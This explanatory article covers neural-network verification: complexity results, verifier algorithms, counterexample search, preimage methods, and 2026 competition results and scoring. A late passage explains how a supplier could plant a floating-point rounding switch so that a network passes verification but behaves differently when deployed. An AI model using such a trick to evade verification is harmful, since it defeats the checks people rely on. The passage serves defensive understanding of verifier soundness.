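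Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not a" as 1 − a, and "a or b or c" as

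1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1. The last layer adds up the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether the output reaches this number would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

However, the network's inputs are real numbers, and three inputs of 1/3 would also satisfy "a or b or c". Katz and colleagues therefore added units meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units accept every input between 0 and 1. Their replacement is our small network with one input fixed at 1/2. It computes the distance from x to 1/2 as ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) and requires the result to be 1/2, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

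Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the satisfying input as the certificate without showing that some such input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the combination of ReLUs that are on and off. Once that combination is fixed, the query becomes a linear program, and a linear program with rational coefficients always has a short solution if it has any. It follows that queries with a bounded number of ReLUs take only polynomial time, however many linear units the network has.

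Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even when the network is simplified to one hidden layer and one output, and also when its weights and constants are limited to three values (one negative, zero and one positive). These are worst-case results, and many practical queries are much easier.

A verifier can always decide a query about a ReLU network in finite time by trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. It is less clear whether a method that always finishes exists for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1). Isac and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They proved that an algorithm can decide all queries about such networks if and only if an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and the exponential function.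 Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second algorithm exists, and the question was still open when they wrote.

In one direction the proof is short, because a sigmoid y = σ(x) is just the equation y · (exp(x) + 1) = exp(x). For the other direction they had to build a logarithm out of activation functions. Between 0 and 1 they use

ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

This step needs NLReLU, so the proof does not show that verifying networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh is as hard as Tarski's problem. If the user accepts a small error in the output, the problem becomes decidable and is again NP-complete.

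### Bounds and splits

Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by computing an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds. If it doesn't, the property may still hold, because the part outside Y may contain no output that the network can produce.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound the output. It tracks a lowest and a highest value for each unit. In the small network, z lies in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1] and y lies in [0, 2]. This proves "y ≤ 2.5" but not "y ≤ 1.5". An output of 2 would need h1 = h2 = 1, which no input produces, but interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units depend on the same z. In deeper networks such errors build up from layer to layer. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) calls this the wrapping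 effect and attributes much of the failure to prove true properties to it.

Linear bounds keep the dependence on z. If a ReLU's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives

h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (−z + 1)/2.

When we add these, z cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. That proves "y ≤ 1.5" without considering any cases.

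Even interval arithmetic gives an exact bound after splitting on the sign of z. Where z ≥ 0, h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 is 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. The other half is symmetric.

A verifier can also split the input box into smaller ones. Halving the range of x1 gives y ≤ 1.5 in both halves, which is just enough, and halving both ranges gives y ≤ 1 in all four quarters. But Liang and colleagues point out that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every pixel once in a 28-by-28 image would produce 2^784 boxes.

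### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs that assigns a trial value to every variable and repairs values outside their bounds while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation.

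Take the query y ≥ 0.9, whose solutions all violate "y ≤ 0.8". Let z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1 be the inputs of the two ReLUs. Reluplex could proceed as follows:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The equations hold, but y is too small.
2. Reluplex raises y to 0.9. Since y = h1 + h2, it also raises h1 to 0.9.
3. All bounds now hold, but h1 is 0.9 while ReLU(z1) is 0. Reluplex raises z1 to 0.9 to match.
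4. Since z1 = x1 − x2, it raises x1 to 0.9, and z2 becomes −0.9.
5. h2 is still 0, which equals ReLU(−0.9). Everything holds, so the answer is "sat", with the input (0.9, 0).

Reluplex never had to decide in advance which unit was on.

For y ≥ 1.5, no sequence of repairs can succeed. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues had Reluplex split on a ReLU after repairing it five times. Suppose it splits on h1. If z1 ≥ 0, then z2 = −z1 is at most 0, so h2 is 0 and y = z1 ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The case z1 ≤ 0 fails in the same way, so Reluplex returns "unsat" after one split.

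The split on h1 also settled h2. In larger networks, settling other ReLUs this way saves a lot of work. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others. For the ACAS Xu properties that Reluplex decided, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 21 to 69, depending on the property, in networks with 300 ReLUs. Even so, proving property 1 for 41 networks took 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours.

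A contradiction can also rule out more than the latest split. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds that the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, also records the combination of choices behind a contradiction so that it never tries that combination again, a technique called clause learning.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries whose answer was "sat", with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Two of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved two queries each, and the others solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting into cases.

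### Mixed-integer encoding

Optimisers such as Gurobi accept linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU in this form, one adds a variable s for the part that the ReLU cuts off and a switch δ that is 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z and output h, Sälzer and Lange give the constraints

z = h − s,
0 ≤ h ≤ M⁺(1 − δ),
0 ≤ s ≤ M⁻δ,

where M⁺ and M⁻ are constants chosen so that z always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If δ = 0, then s = 0 and h = z, so the unit is on. If δ = 1, then h = 0 and the unit is off. Suitable constants are sure to exist only when the input region is bounded.

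The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. It branches into δ = 0 and δ = 1 only if this relaxed version does not decide the query.

The choice of constants affects whether the solver has to branch. With M⁺ = M⁻ = 1 in the small network, adding the two upper limits gives h1 + s ≤ 1. Since s = h1 − z, h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the linear upper bound from before. The same holds for h2, so the relaxed program proves y ≤ 1 and the solver never branches. With both constants at 10, the same steps give h1 ≤ (z + 10)/2 and only y ≤ 10, so the solver has to branch. Verifiers therefore compute tight bounds for every unit before they call such a solver.

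### Pushing a set through the layers

Another family of verifiers tracks a whole set of points through the network. A layer's weights and constants only stretch, rotate and shift the set, and a suitable representation can capture the result exactly. The ReLUs bend the set, so the verifier approximates the result or splits the set into pieces.

A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. The inputs of the small network are x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2, so z = 0.5e1 − 0.5e2. At a ReLU whose input ranges over [−1, 1], the output lies in a slanted band between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. A new unknown represents the position within the band:

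h1 = z/2 + 1/4 + e3/4,
h2 = −z/2 + 1/4 + e4/4.

The sum is y = 1/2 + e3/4 + e4/4, which lies in [0, 1]. This result is exact for this network, but in general the band contains points that the ReLU never produces, and each undecided ReLU adds another unknown. The arithmetic is simple enough to run in large batches on graphics processors. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT both rely on zonotopes.

A star set also consists of a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, but the multiples can be constrained by any linear inequalities. An exact star method splits the set in two at each undecided ReLU. For the small network, this gives one star with x1 ≥ x2 and hidden values (x1 − x2, 0), and another with x1 ≤ x2 and hidden values (0, x2 − x1). Together they form the L-shaped set from the first section. A linear program finds the largest y on each star, which is 1 for both.

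The number of stars can double at every undecided ReLU, so the approximate version keeps a single star and adds a variable for each such ReLU. For h1 the new constraints are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z and h1 ≤ (z + 1)/2. They describe a triangle inside the zonotope's band, so they are more precise, but the verifier has to solve linear programs to compute the bounds. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected, NNV tries approximate methods first and uses the exact one only if they fail to prove the property.

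Liang and colleagues instead reduce the work by analyzing only part of the input region X. If a network is continuous and invertible with a continuous inverse, it maps the boundary of X onto the boundary of the reachable set. If the safe set also has no holes, checking the boundary of X is enough. ReLU networks usually have no such inverse, because a ReLU sends every negative number to zero. For these networks, Liang and colleagues look for parts of X where the network locally has a continuous inverse and leave those parts out of the computation.

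### Linear bounds with branch and bound

α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2026 competition, uses linear bounds on most queries. It works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on y, it starts with y = h1 + h2 and replaces each hidden unit by one of its linear bounds: the upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive, the lower line if it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find, since each input simply takes one end of its range. Terms that depend on the same earlier unit can cancel along the way, as z did above.

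The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. In the small network, h1 ≥ α1·z and h2 ≥ −α2·z, so

y ≥ (α1 − α2)z.

With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, the lower bound is only y ≥ −1, because z can be −1. With equal slopes, it is y ≥ 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that most improves the bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a correct bound, so α,β-CROWN can stop at any point.

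If the bound does not prove the property, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem, bounds each part separately, discards the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *PREMAP* that splitting the input box works well with few inputs, but that inputs with many dimensions, such as images, require splitting on ReLUs. Splitting the input box therefore suits the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs.

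A split on a ReLU adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, and the β multipliers put this condition to use. In the half where z ≥ 0, h1 is exactly z. With the slope for h2 set to 0, the lower bound is y ≥ z. Its minimum over the full input box is still −1, because the simple minimisation over the box ignores the condition z ≥ 0. But for any β ≥ 0,

y ≥ z − βz

also holds in this half, since βz is not negative there. With β = 1 the bound becomes y ≥ 0. The verifier tunes β together with α and so avoids calling a linear-programming solver for every part.

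In the worst case, branch and bound splits the region until every ReLU is decided, then solves a linear program for each remaining part. For "y ≤ 0.8", the upper bound is 1 in both halves, so the bounds don't prove the property. In the half where z ≥ 0, the network is linear and its largest output is at (1, 0), which is a counterexample.

### Searching for a counterexample

Many verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. The usual method is projected gradient descent, also known as a gradient attack. It starts at a point in X and computes how the output changes with each input. It then takes a step towards a violation and moves any input that has left the region back to the nearest bound.

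Suppose the attack on "y ≤ 0.8" starts at (0.6, 0.5), where y = 0.1. Increasing x1 and decreasing x2 both raise y. With steps of 0.2, the attack moves to (0.8, 0.3) and then stops at (1.0, 0.1), where y = 0.9.

Each attack step takes little more computation than running the network forwards and backwards once. A successful attack shows that the property is false, so the verifier doesn't have to try to prove it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe as a baseline, runs such an attack first and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. Agate, another entrant, runs the attack and the proof attempt in parallel.

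An attack can fail even when counterexamples exist. If we add one more unit, w = ReLU(y − 0.9), to the small network, the property "w ≤ 0.05" is false, because the input (1, 0) gives w = 0.1. But wherever y is below 0.9, small changes to the input leave w at zero, so the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. This flat region covers 99% of the input square, so if fifty attacks start from random points, there is about a 60% chance that they all start there and find nothing.

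A program that only searches for violations cannot prove a property. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, samples the input region and refines the most extreme outputs with optimisers. It reports "unsat" if the output range it found contains no violation. That range may be smaller than the true one, and SobolBox's developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

### The verdict "unknown"

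A verifier returns "unknown" when it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample. Suppose it combines a gradient attack with interval arithmetic on the small network. The attack finds outputs up to 1, and the intervals guarantee that y is at most 2. For the property "y ≤ c", the verifier then returns "sat" if c is below 1 and "unsat" if c is 2 or more. If 1 ≤ c < 2, as in "y ≤ 1.5", it returns "unknown", although the property is true. In the example with w, a failed attack and a linear bound of 0.1 also give "unknown", but there the property is false. An "unknown" result reflects the limits of the computation and should not count as even weak evidence for either answer.

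An incomplete verifier such as SuperSimple stops at this point. A complete one would eventually reach a verdict by splitting further, but it may run out of time or memory first. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, α,β-CROWN had 300 seconds to show that a handwritten-digit classifier keeps its answer when every pixel may change by up to 0.04. It proved the property for changes of up to 0.026 but returned "unknown" for 0.04.

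### Answers that say more than yes or no

The verifier returns "sat" for both "y ≤ 0.8", which the small network violates on 4% of the input square, and "y ≤ 0.99", which it violates on only 0.01%. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that, for networks that choose actions, a yes-or-no verdict cannot distinguish a network that nearly always violates a requirement from one that violates it only in extremely rare cases.

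One remedy is to compute the full set of violating inputs. Exact star sets allow this because the output is a linear function of the input on each star. The verifier adds the negation of the output constraint to each star, and the inputs that remain are the violating ones. For "y ≤ 0.8", the negation is y > 0.8. The star with x1 ≥ x2 leaves the triangle x1 − x2 > 0.8, and the other star leaves its mirror image. NNV can construct and draw such sets.

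Other methods compute the preimage of Y, all the inputs in X whose output lies in Y. The exact preimage also requires splitting the region into linear pieces. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) works backwards through the layers and identifies the splitting at each activation function as the bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues timed an exact method on nine networks for aircraft collision avoidance, called VCAS. It took about 6,400 seconds on average and returned 131 polytopes.

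The program PREMAP approximates the preimage from inside or outside. For an inner approximation, it uses linear bounds to find inputs that certainly satisfy the constraint. For "y ≤ 0.8" in the small network, the upper bound y ≤ 1 certifies no input, so the first inner approximation is empty. After a split on the sign of z, y equals z in one half, and PREMAP can certify every input there with x1 − x2 ≤ 0.8. The two halves together give the exact preimage.

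To build an outer approximation, PREMAP removes inputs that certainly violate the constraint. The lower bound y ≥ z rules out every input with x1 − x2 > 0.8. The remaining inputs cover 98% of the square, while the true preimage covers 96%.

PREMAP reuses the α and β parameters but tunes them to bring the approximation as close as possible in volume to the exact preimage, whereas an ordinary verifier tunes them for the worst input. On the VCAS networks, PREMAP found inner approximations in about 11 seconds on average. These consisted of 15 polytopes and covered about 91% of the exact preimage.

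Image inputs are harder to handle. In one test, Zhang and colleagues let the pixels in a small patch of a digit image take any value. For a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre, one polytope covered all the allowed images. For 4 by 4 pixels, 678 polytopes covered only 43% of the preimage after more than eight minutes. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues introduced a faster version of the method, PREMAP2, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025). It also handles convolutional networks, the standard type for images. They report that it runs at least ten times as fast on control tasks and finishes about three times as many of the harder patch problems within the time limit.

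An inner approximation can also prove the weaker property that at least a share p of the region satisfies the constraint. For example, "y ≤ 0.8" does not hold on the whole region, but it holds on at least 96% of it (p = 0.96). An outer approximation cannot prove the weaker property, because it may include inputs that violate the constraint.

Every input in PREMAP's inner polytopes provably satisfies the constraint, but the polytopes' exact volumes are slow to compute in high dimensions, so PREMAP estimates them by random sampling. The resulting figure for the share of the input region they cover therefore has a statistical error. PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals for the volumes.

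Counting methods directly measure the violation rate, which is the share of inputs that violate the constraint. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) describes an exact algorithm that uses a verifier to check whether a region contains a violating input and whether it contains a satisfying one. If the region contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Once every part is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, the algorithm adds up the sizes of the unsafe parts.

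In the small network, the edges of the two violating triangles run diagonally, so some boxes would always contain both violating and satisfying inputs, and the cutting would never end. Limiting the inputs to a finite grid avoids this. With two decimal places per input, there are 10,201 possible inputs, and 420 of them (4.1%) violate "y ≤ 0.8". An earlier tool, ProVe, instead over-approximates the unsafe part of the region and returns the share of the region it covers, so its figure may be too high.

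The violation rate is the probability of a violation only if every input in the region is equally likely. Real encounters between aircraft are not spread evenly over distances, angles and speeds, so a network that violates a constraint on 4% of a region could violate it in far more, or far fewer, than 4% of the real encounters there. PREMAP2 lets the user supply a non-uniform distribution over the inputs, but the accuracy of the resulting share then depends on how closely that distribution matches real encounters.

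## Which queries can be settled today, and when is the verdict wrong?

In 2017 the ten ACAS Xu properties were close to the limit of what a program could decide. Katz and colleagues gave Reluplex 171 queries, each pairing one property with one network. It settled 166 of them in about 244 hours of computing and timed out on the other five. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 queries in the current ACAS Xu benchmark. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck, each settled all 186. The network satisfies the property in 139 of these queries and violates it in the other 47.

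| No. | Reluplex, 2017 | Hours | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 | Holds for all 45 |
| 2 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 | Holds for 6, fails for 39 |
| 3 | Holds for 42 | 7.8 | Holds for 42, fails for 3 |
| 4 | Holds for 42 | 3.5 | Holds for 42, fails for 3 |
| 5 | Holds | 5.4 | Holds |
| 6 | Holds | 50 | Holds |
| 7 | Timeout | – | Fails |
| 8 | Fails | 11 | Fails |
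| 9 | Holds | 28 | Holds |
| 10 | Holds | 5.5 | Holds |

Ladner and colleagues list the verdicts by query number without naming the property, so the last column is based on the assumption that the numbers follow the properties in order. The verdicts fit this assumption, because properties 3 and 4 fail on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out.

PyRAT proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, not counting its start-up time. Reluplex took 50 hours on property 6, while PyRAT took ten seconds. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since PyRAT and α,β-CROWN ran on machines with graphics processors. But nnenum, a star-set verifier that ran without a graphics processor, also proved all 139 properties that hold.

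About a quarter of the queries ended in a counterexample, although the properties all sound like common sense. Most of the failures concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues came to accept these violations because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network whose last advisory was a turn may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. They took the failure of property 8 more seriously. The network's output on that counterexample differed from the lookup table's, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and they planned to retrain the network. A counterexample shows only that the network violates the property, and someone still has to decide which of the two to change.

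The two records conflict only on property 2. Katz and colleagues report violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, and the 2026 results show violations in 34. Neither paper explains the difference. In 2026 at least five tools proved the property for each of the two networks where it holds, so the later count is probably right for the files and bounds that the competition used. A slightly different bound in the 2017 query, or a rounding error, could account for the extra violation.

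### Where success thins out

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them, Vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. One benchmark, on small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, contributed 1,080 of the queries, and the top two tools settled all of these. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%.

An AI coding agent wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN and 1,813.6 for PyRAT, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result for it.

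The scores need some care. Each benchmark contributes up to 100 points, and a tool's score on it is a percentage of what the best tool achieved. A score of 100 can therefore go with many unsettled queries, as some of the image benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved by the best tool | Violations found by the best tool | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
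| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |

Network size explains little of this. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, more than thirty times as many as the networks in the CIFAR-100 set, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 queries. The traffic-sign networks, which replace ReLUs with a step function that outputs only +1 or −1, have fewer than two million parameters, and no tool proved anything about them.

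The size of the input region matters more. Some VGG-16 queries let only one pixel of the image vary, while others let every pixel vary. When one pixel varies, few ReLUs can switch, so most of this huge network behaves as one linear formula. MetaRoom queries cover what a robot's camera sees when it moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. A 99% success rate on regions this small gives little reason to expect success on the larger movements of a working robot.

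Katz and colleagues measured how proof time grows with the size of the input region on one ACAS Xu network. They asked whether the network's advisory stays the same when every input may change by up to δ. Around one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for δ = 0.025, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. Making the region ten times wider in each direction increased the running time more than 2,000-fold.

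The benchmark's creators removed every CIFAR-100 image that plain linear bounds could already verify. SuperSimple, the baseline tool, relies on such bounds for its proofs. It found all 33 known violations among the remaining queries but proved nothing. The 80% in the table is therefore a success rate on queries that a simple method could not verify, and the rate over all test images would be higher.

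The certified-training set shows how much the choice of queries can change the percentage that a tool settles. Its six networks come from a training method designed to make robustness easier to prove. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the set, first ran α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, on 60,000 queries about these networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and only 5% timed out. For each network, he then drew two queries that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. By design, then, α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle 30% of the queries in the benchmark. It settles 95% of the original queries but only 63.3% of those in the benchmark.

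The 5% is still a practical problem. On one image task, a wider version of a network classified 85.4% of the test images correctly, up from 83.5% for the narrower one, but the share of images for which the verifier could certify a correct and robust answer fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. Timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. That 7.7-point rise is larger than the 5.7-point drop in certified images, so the wider network may be just as robust, even though the verifier couldn't prove it in the time allowed.

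How a network is written can also affect how hard a query is to settle. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, while PyRAT settled 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

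Entrants in the competition propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. On one of these, which tests the stability of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, while no other tool settled more than nine. A ranking based on such benchmarks partly measures which problems each team has worked on.

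### What the penalties count

A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. The organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation bears the burden of proof. The organisers run the network on its counterexample, and if the output confirms the violation, every tool that answered "unsat" loses points.

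| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

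Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no incorrect results.

These figures count both wrong verdicts and correctly reported violations whose counterexample was missing or faulty. Agate's total comes largely from the second kind. Its developer, David Shriver, attributed the poor results partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, all 46 of Agate's penalties fall on queries where other tools found a real violation, so Agate's verdicts were correct but its counterexamples were missing or faulty.

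Some of the other errors can be inferred from the rules. ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were on properties 5, 9 and 10. Several tools proved these properties, so ACT must have reported violations that do not exist. All three properties require the network to choose one particular advisory, so their queries contain an "or". This suggests that ACT has a bug in how it handles such queries, though the results alone cannot confirm it. α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on a query that no other tool settled. An answer of "unsat" would not have been penalized, because no other tool had a counterexample to contradict it, so α,β-CROWN must have returned a counterexample that failed the check.

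For someone relying on a verifier, a false "holds" is the dangerous error, because a false alarm comes with an input that anyone can test. The published counts do not separate these two errors. The competition also gives 10 points for a correct "unsat" ("holds") verdict, whether the tool proved it or guessed. SobolBox, which only samples and optimises, received points for 204 "unsat" verdicts, 115 of them on ACAS Xu. As far as anyone knows, these verdicts are correct, but SobolBox proved none of them. It was penalised twice, both times on image-generator queries for which other tools had found counterexamples.

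### Why a false "holds" can go unnoticed

Consider a program that prints "unsat" for every query without looking at the network. It loses points only where some other tool finds a valid counterexample. If that happens for a share p of the queries, its average score per query is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

which is positive whenever p is below 1/16, or about 6%. In four of the 24 main benchmarks, including VGG-16, no tool found any violation, and this program would have received full marks on all four. On LinearizeNN, where one query in 60 has a counterexample, it would have scored 73 out of 100, compared with SuperSimple's honest 25.

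The vision-transformer benchmark is one of those four. Its two networks are very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that classify images. The α,β-CROWN team built the set by removing every image for which a strong gradient attack found a counterexample and every image that simple bounds could verify. The team warns that the resulting benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

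ACT reported that all 200 properties in this set hold, while α,β-CROWN reported this for 123, Vibecheck for 111 and PyRAT for 70. But on CIFAR-100, ACT settled less than a quarter of the queries. ACT's method may suit transformers unusually well, or some of its 200 verdicts may be false. Nobody has a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received the full score, and α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark fell to 61.5.

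SoundnessBench is one of two benchmarks that address this weakness. It contains networks with planted counterexamples that are designed to be hard for gradient attacks to find. A verifier with a faulty proof method may then report "holds" for a property that is known to fail. Several tools proved 14 of the 60 queries. Of the other 46, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45, Vibecheck for 39, n2v for 14, NeuralSAT for 13 and PyRAT for seven. CORA and SuperSimple found none, but they also reported no false proofs. They gave no verdict on the queries they could not settle, as a sound but limited verifier should.

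Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU by generating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas and turning each into a network, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. The correct verdict for each network follows from whether its formula is satisfiable. Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) answered all 100 correctly.

In 2026 the organisers still judged disagreements on these sets by the counterexamples tools submitted. They list using the known answers as an idea for future competitions. Even then, such benchmarks can only reveal bugs that show up on their own networks, which are small and built from a few standard operations.

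Agreement between tools is also useful evidence. Five verifiers proved the same 139 ACAS Xu properties, using zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds and clause learning, and they are unlikely to all contain the same programming error. But they read the same query files, so a mistake in a query would affect all five results. Most verifiers also share an assumption about arithmetic.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

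A proof about exact real numbers does not strictly cover the running program, which rounds after each operation. An extreme example makes the gap visible. Take z = x1 − x2 from the small network and compute

w = ReLU(z + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, w equals z whenever z is between 0 and 1. The usual 32-bit format has room for 24 binary digits, so between 16,777,216 and twice that value it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum z + 16,777,216 therefore rounds to 16,777,216, and the program computes w as 0. If x1 ranges from 0.9 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.1, a verifier that uses real numbers will correctly prove "w ≥ 0.8", but every run of the program on these inputs will violate it.

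Training is unlikely to produce such a constant, but a person who supplies a network could put one there on purpose. The supplier could use the rounded unit as a hidden switch that has one value in the verifier's mathematics and another when the network runs, so the network would pass verification and then behave differently in use. Testing might reveal this particular trick, since w is wrong everywhere in the region, but a supplier could make the switch matter only on rare inputs.

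In ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually tiny, and they matter only where a property holds by a narrow margin. If the running program's output never differs from the exact output by more than e anywhere in the region, then a proof that the exact output satisfies y ≤ c − e guarantees y ≤ c for the running program. In the example above, e is almost 1, and the method rightly gives no useful guarantee. It is hard to establish e for a deep network, and its value depends on the hardware and software used. Even the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors.

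Rounding by the verifier is a separate problem. Reluplex used 64-bit floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps of rearranging its equations, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say that these checks and rebuilds increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness, so the 2017 proofs of the ACAS Xu properties are not proofs in the strictest sense.

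A verifier can avoid the problem by always rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but the scope of that claim has narrowed. The claim is unqualified in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU that year. The 2026 tool description limits the claim to CPUs, and PyRAT ran on a machine with both a CPU and a GPU. A user who needs this guarantee therefore has to know which type of processor the tool used.

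### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by no more than a small fixed tolerance. For example, the small network satisfies "y ≤ 1" when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input (1.00005, 0) is just outside this region and gives y = 1.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it counts as a counterexample, so one tool could report a violation while another proves the property, and the rules would accept both answers.

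The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly in the region. The organisers ignore the output a tool reports and recompute it on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the recomputed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that answered "unsat" lose points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. This protects a verifier that has proved a property with a very small margin.

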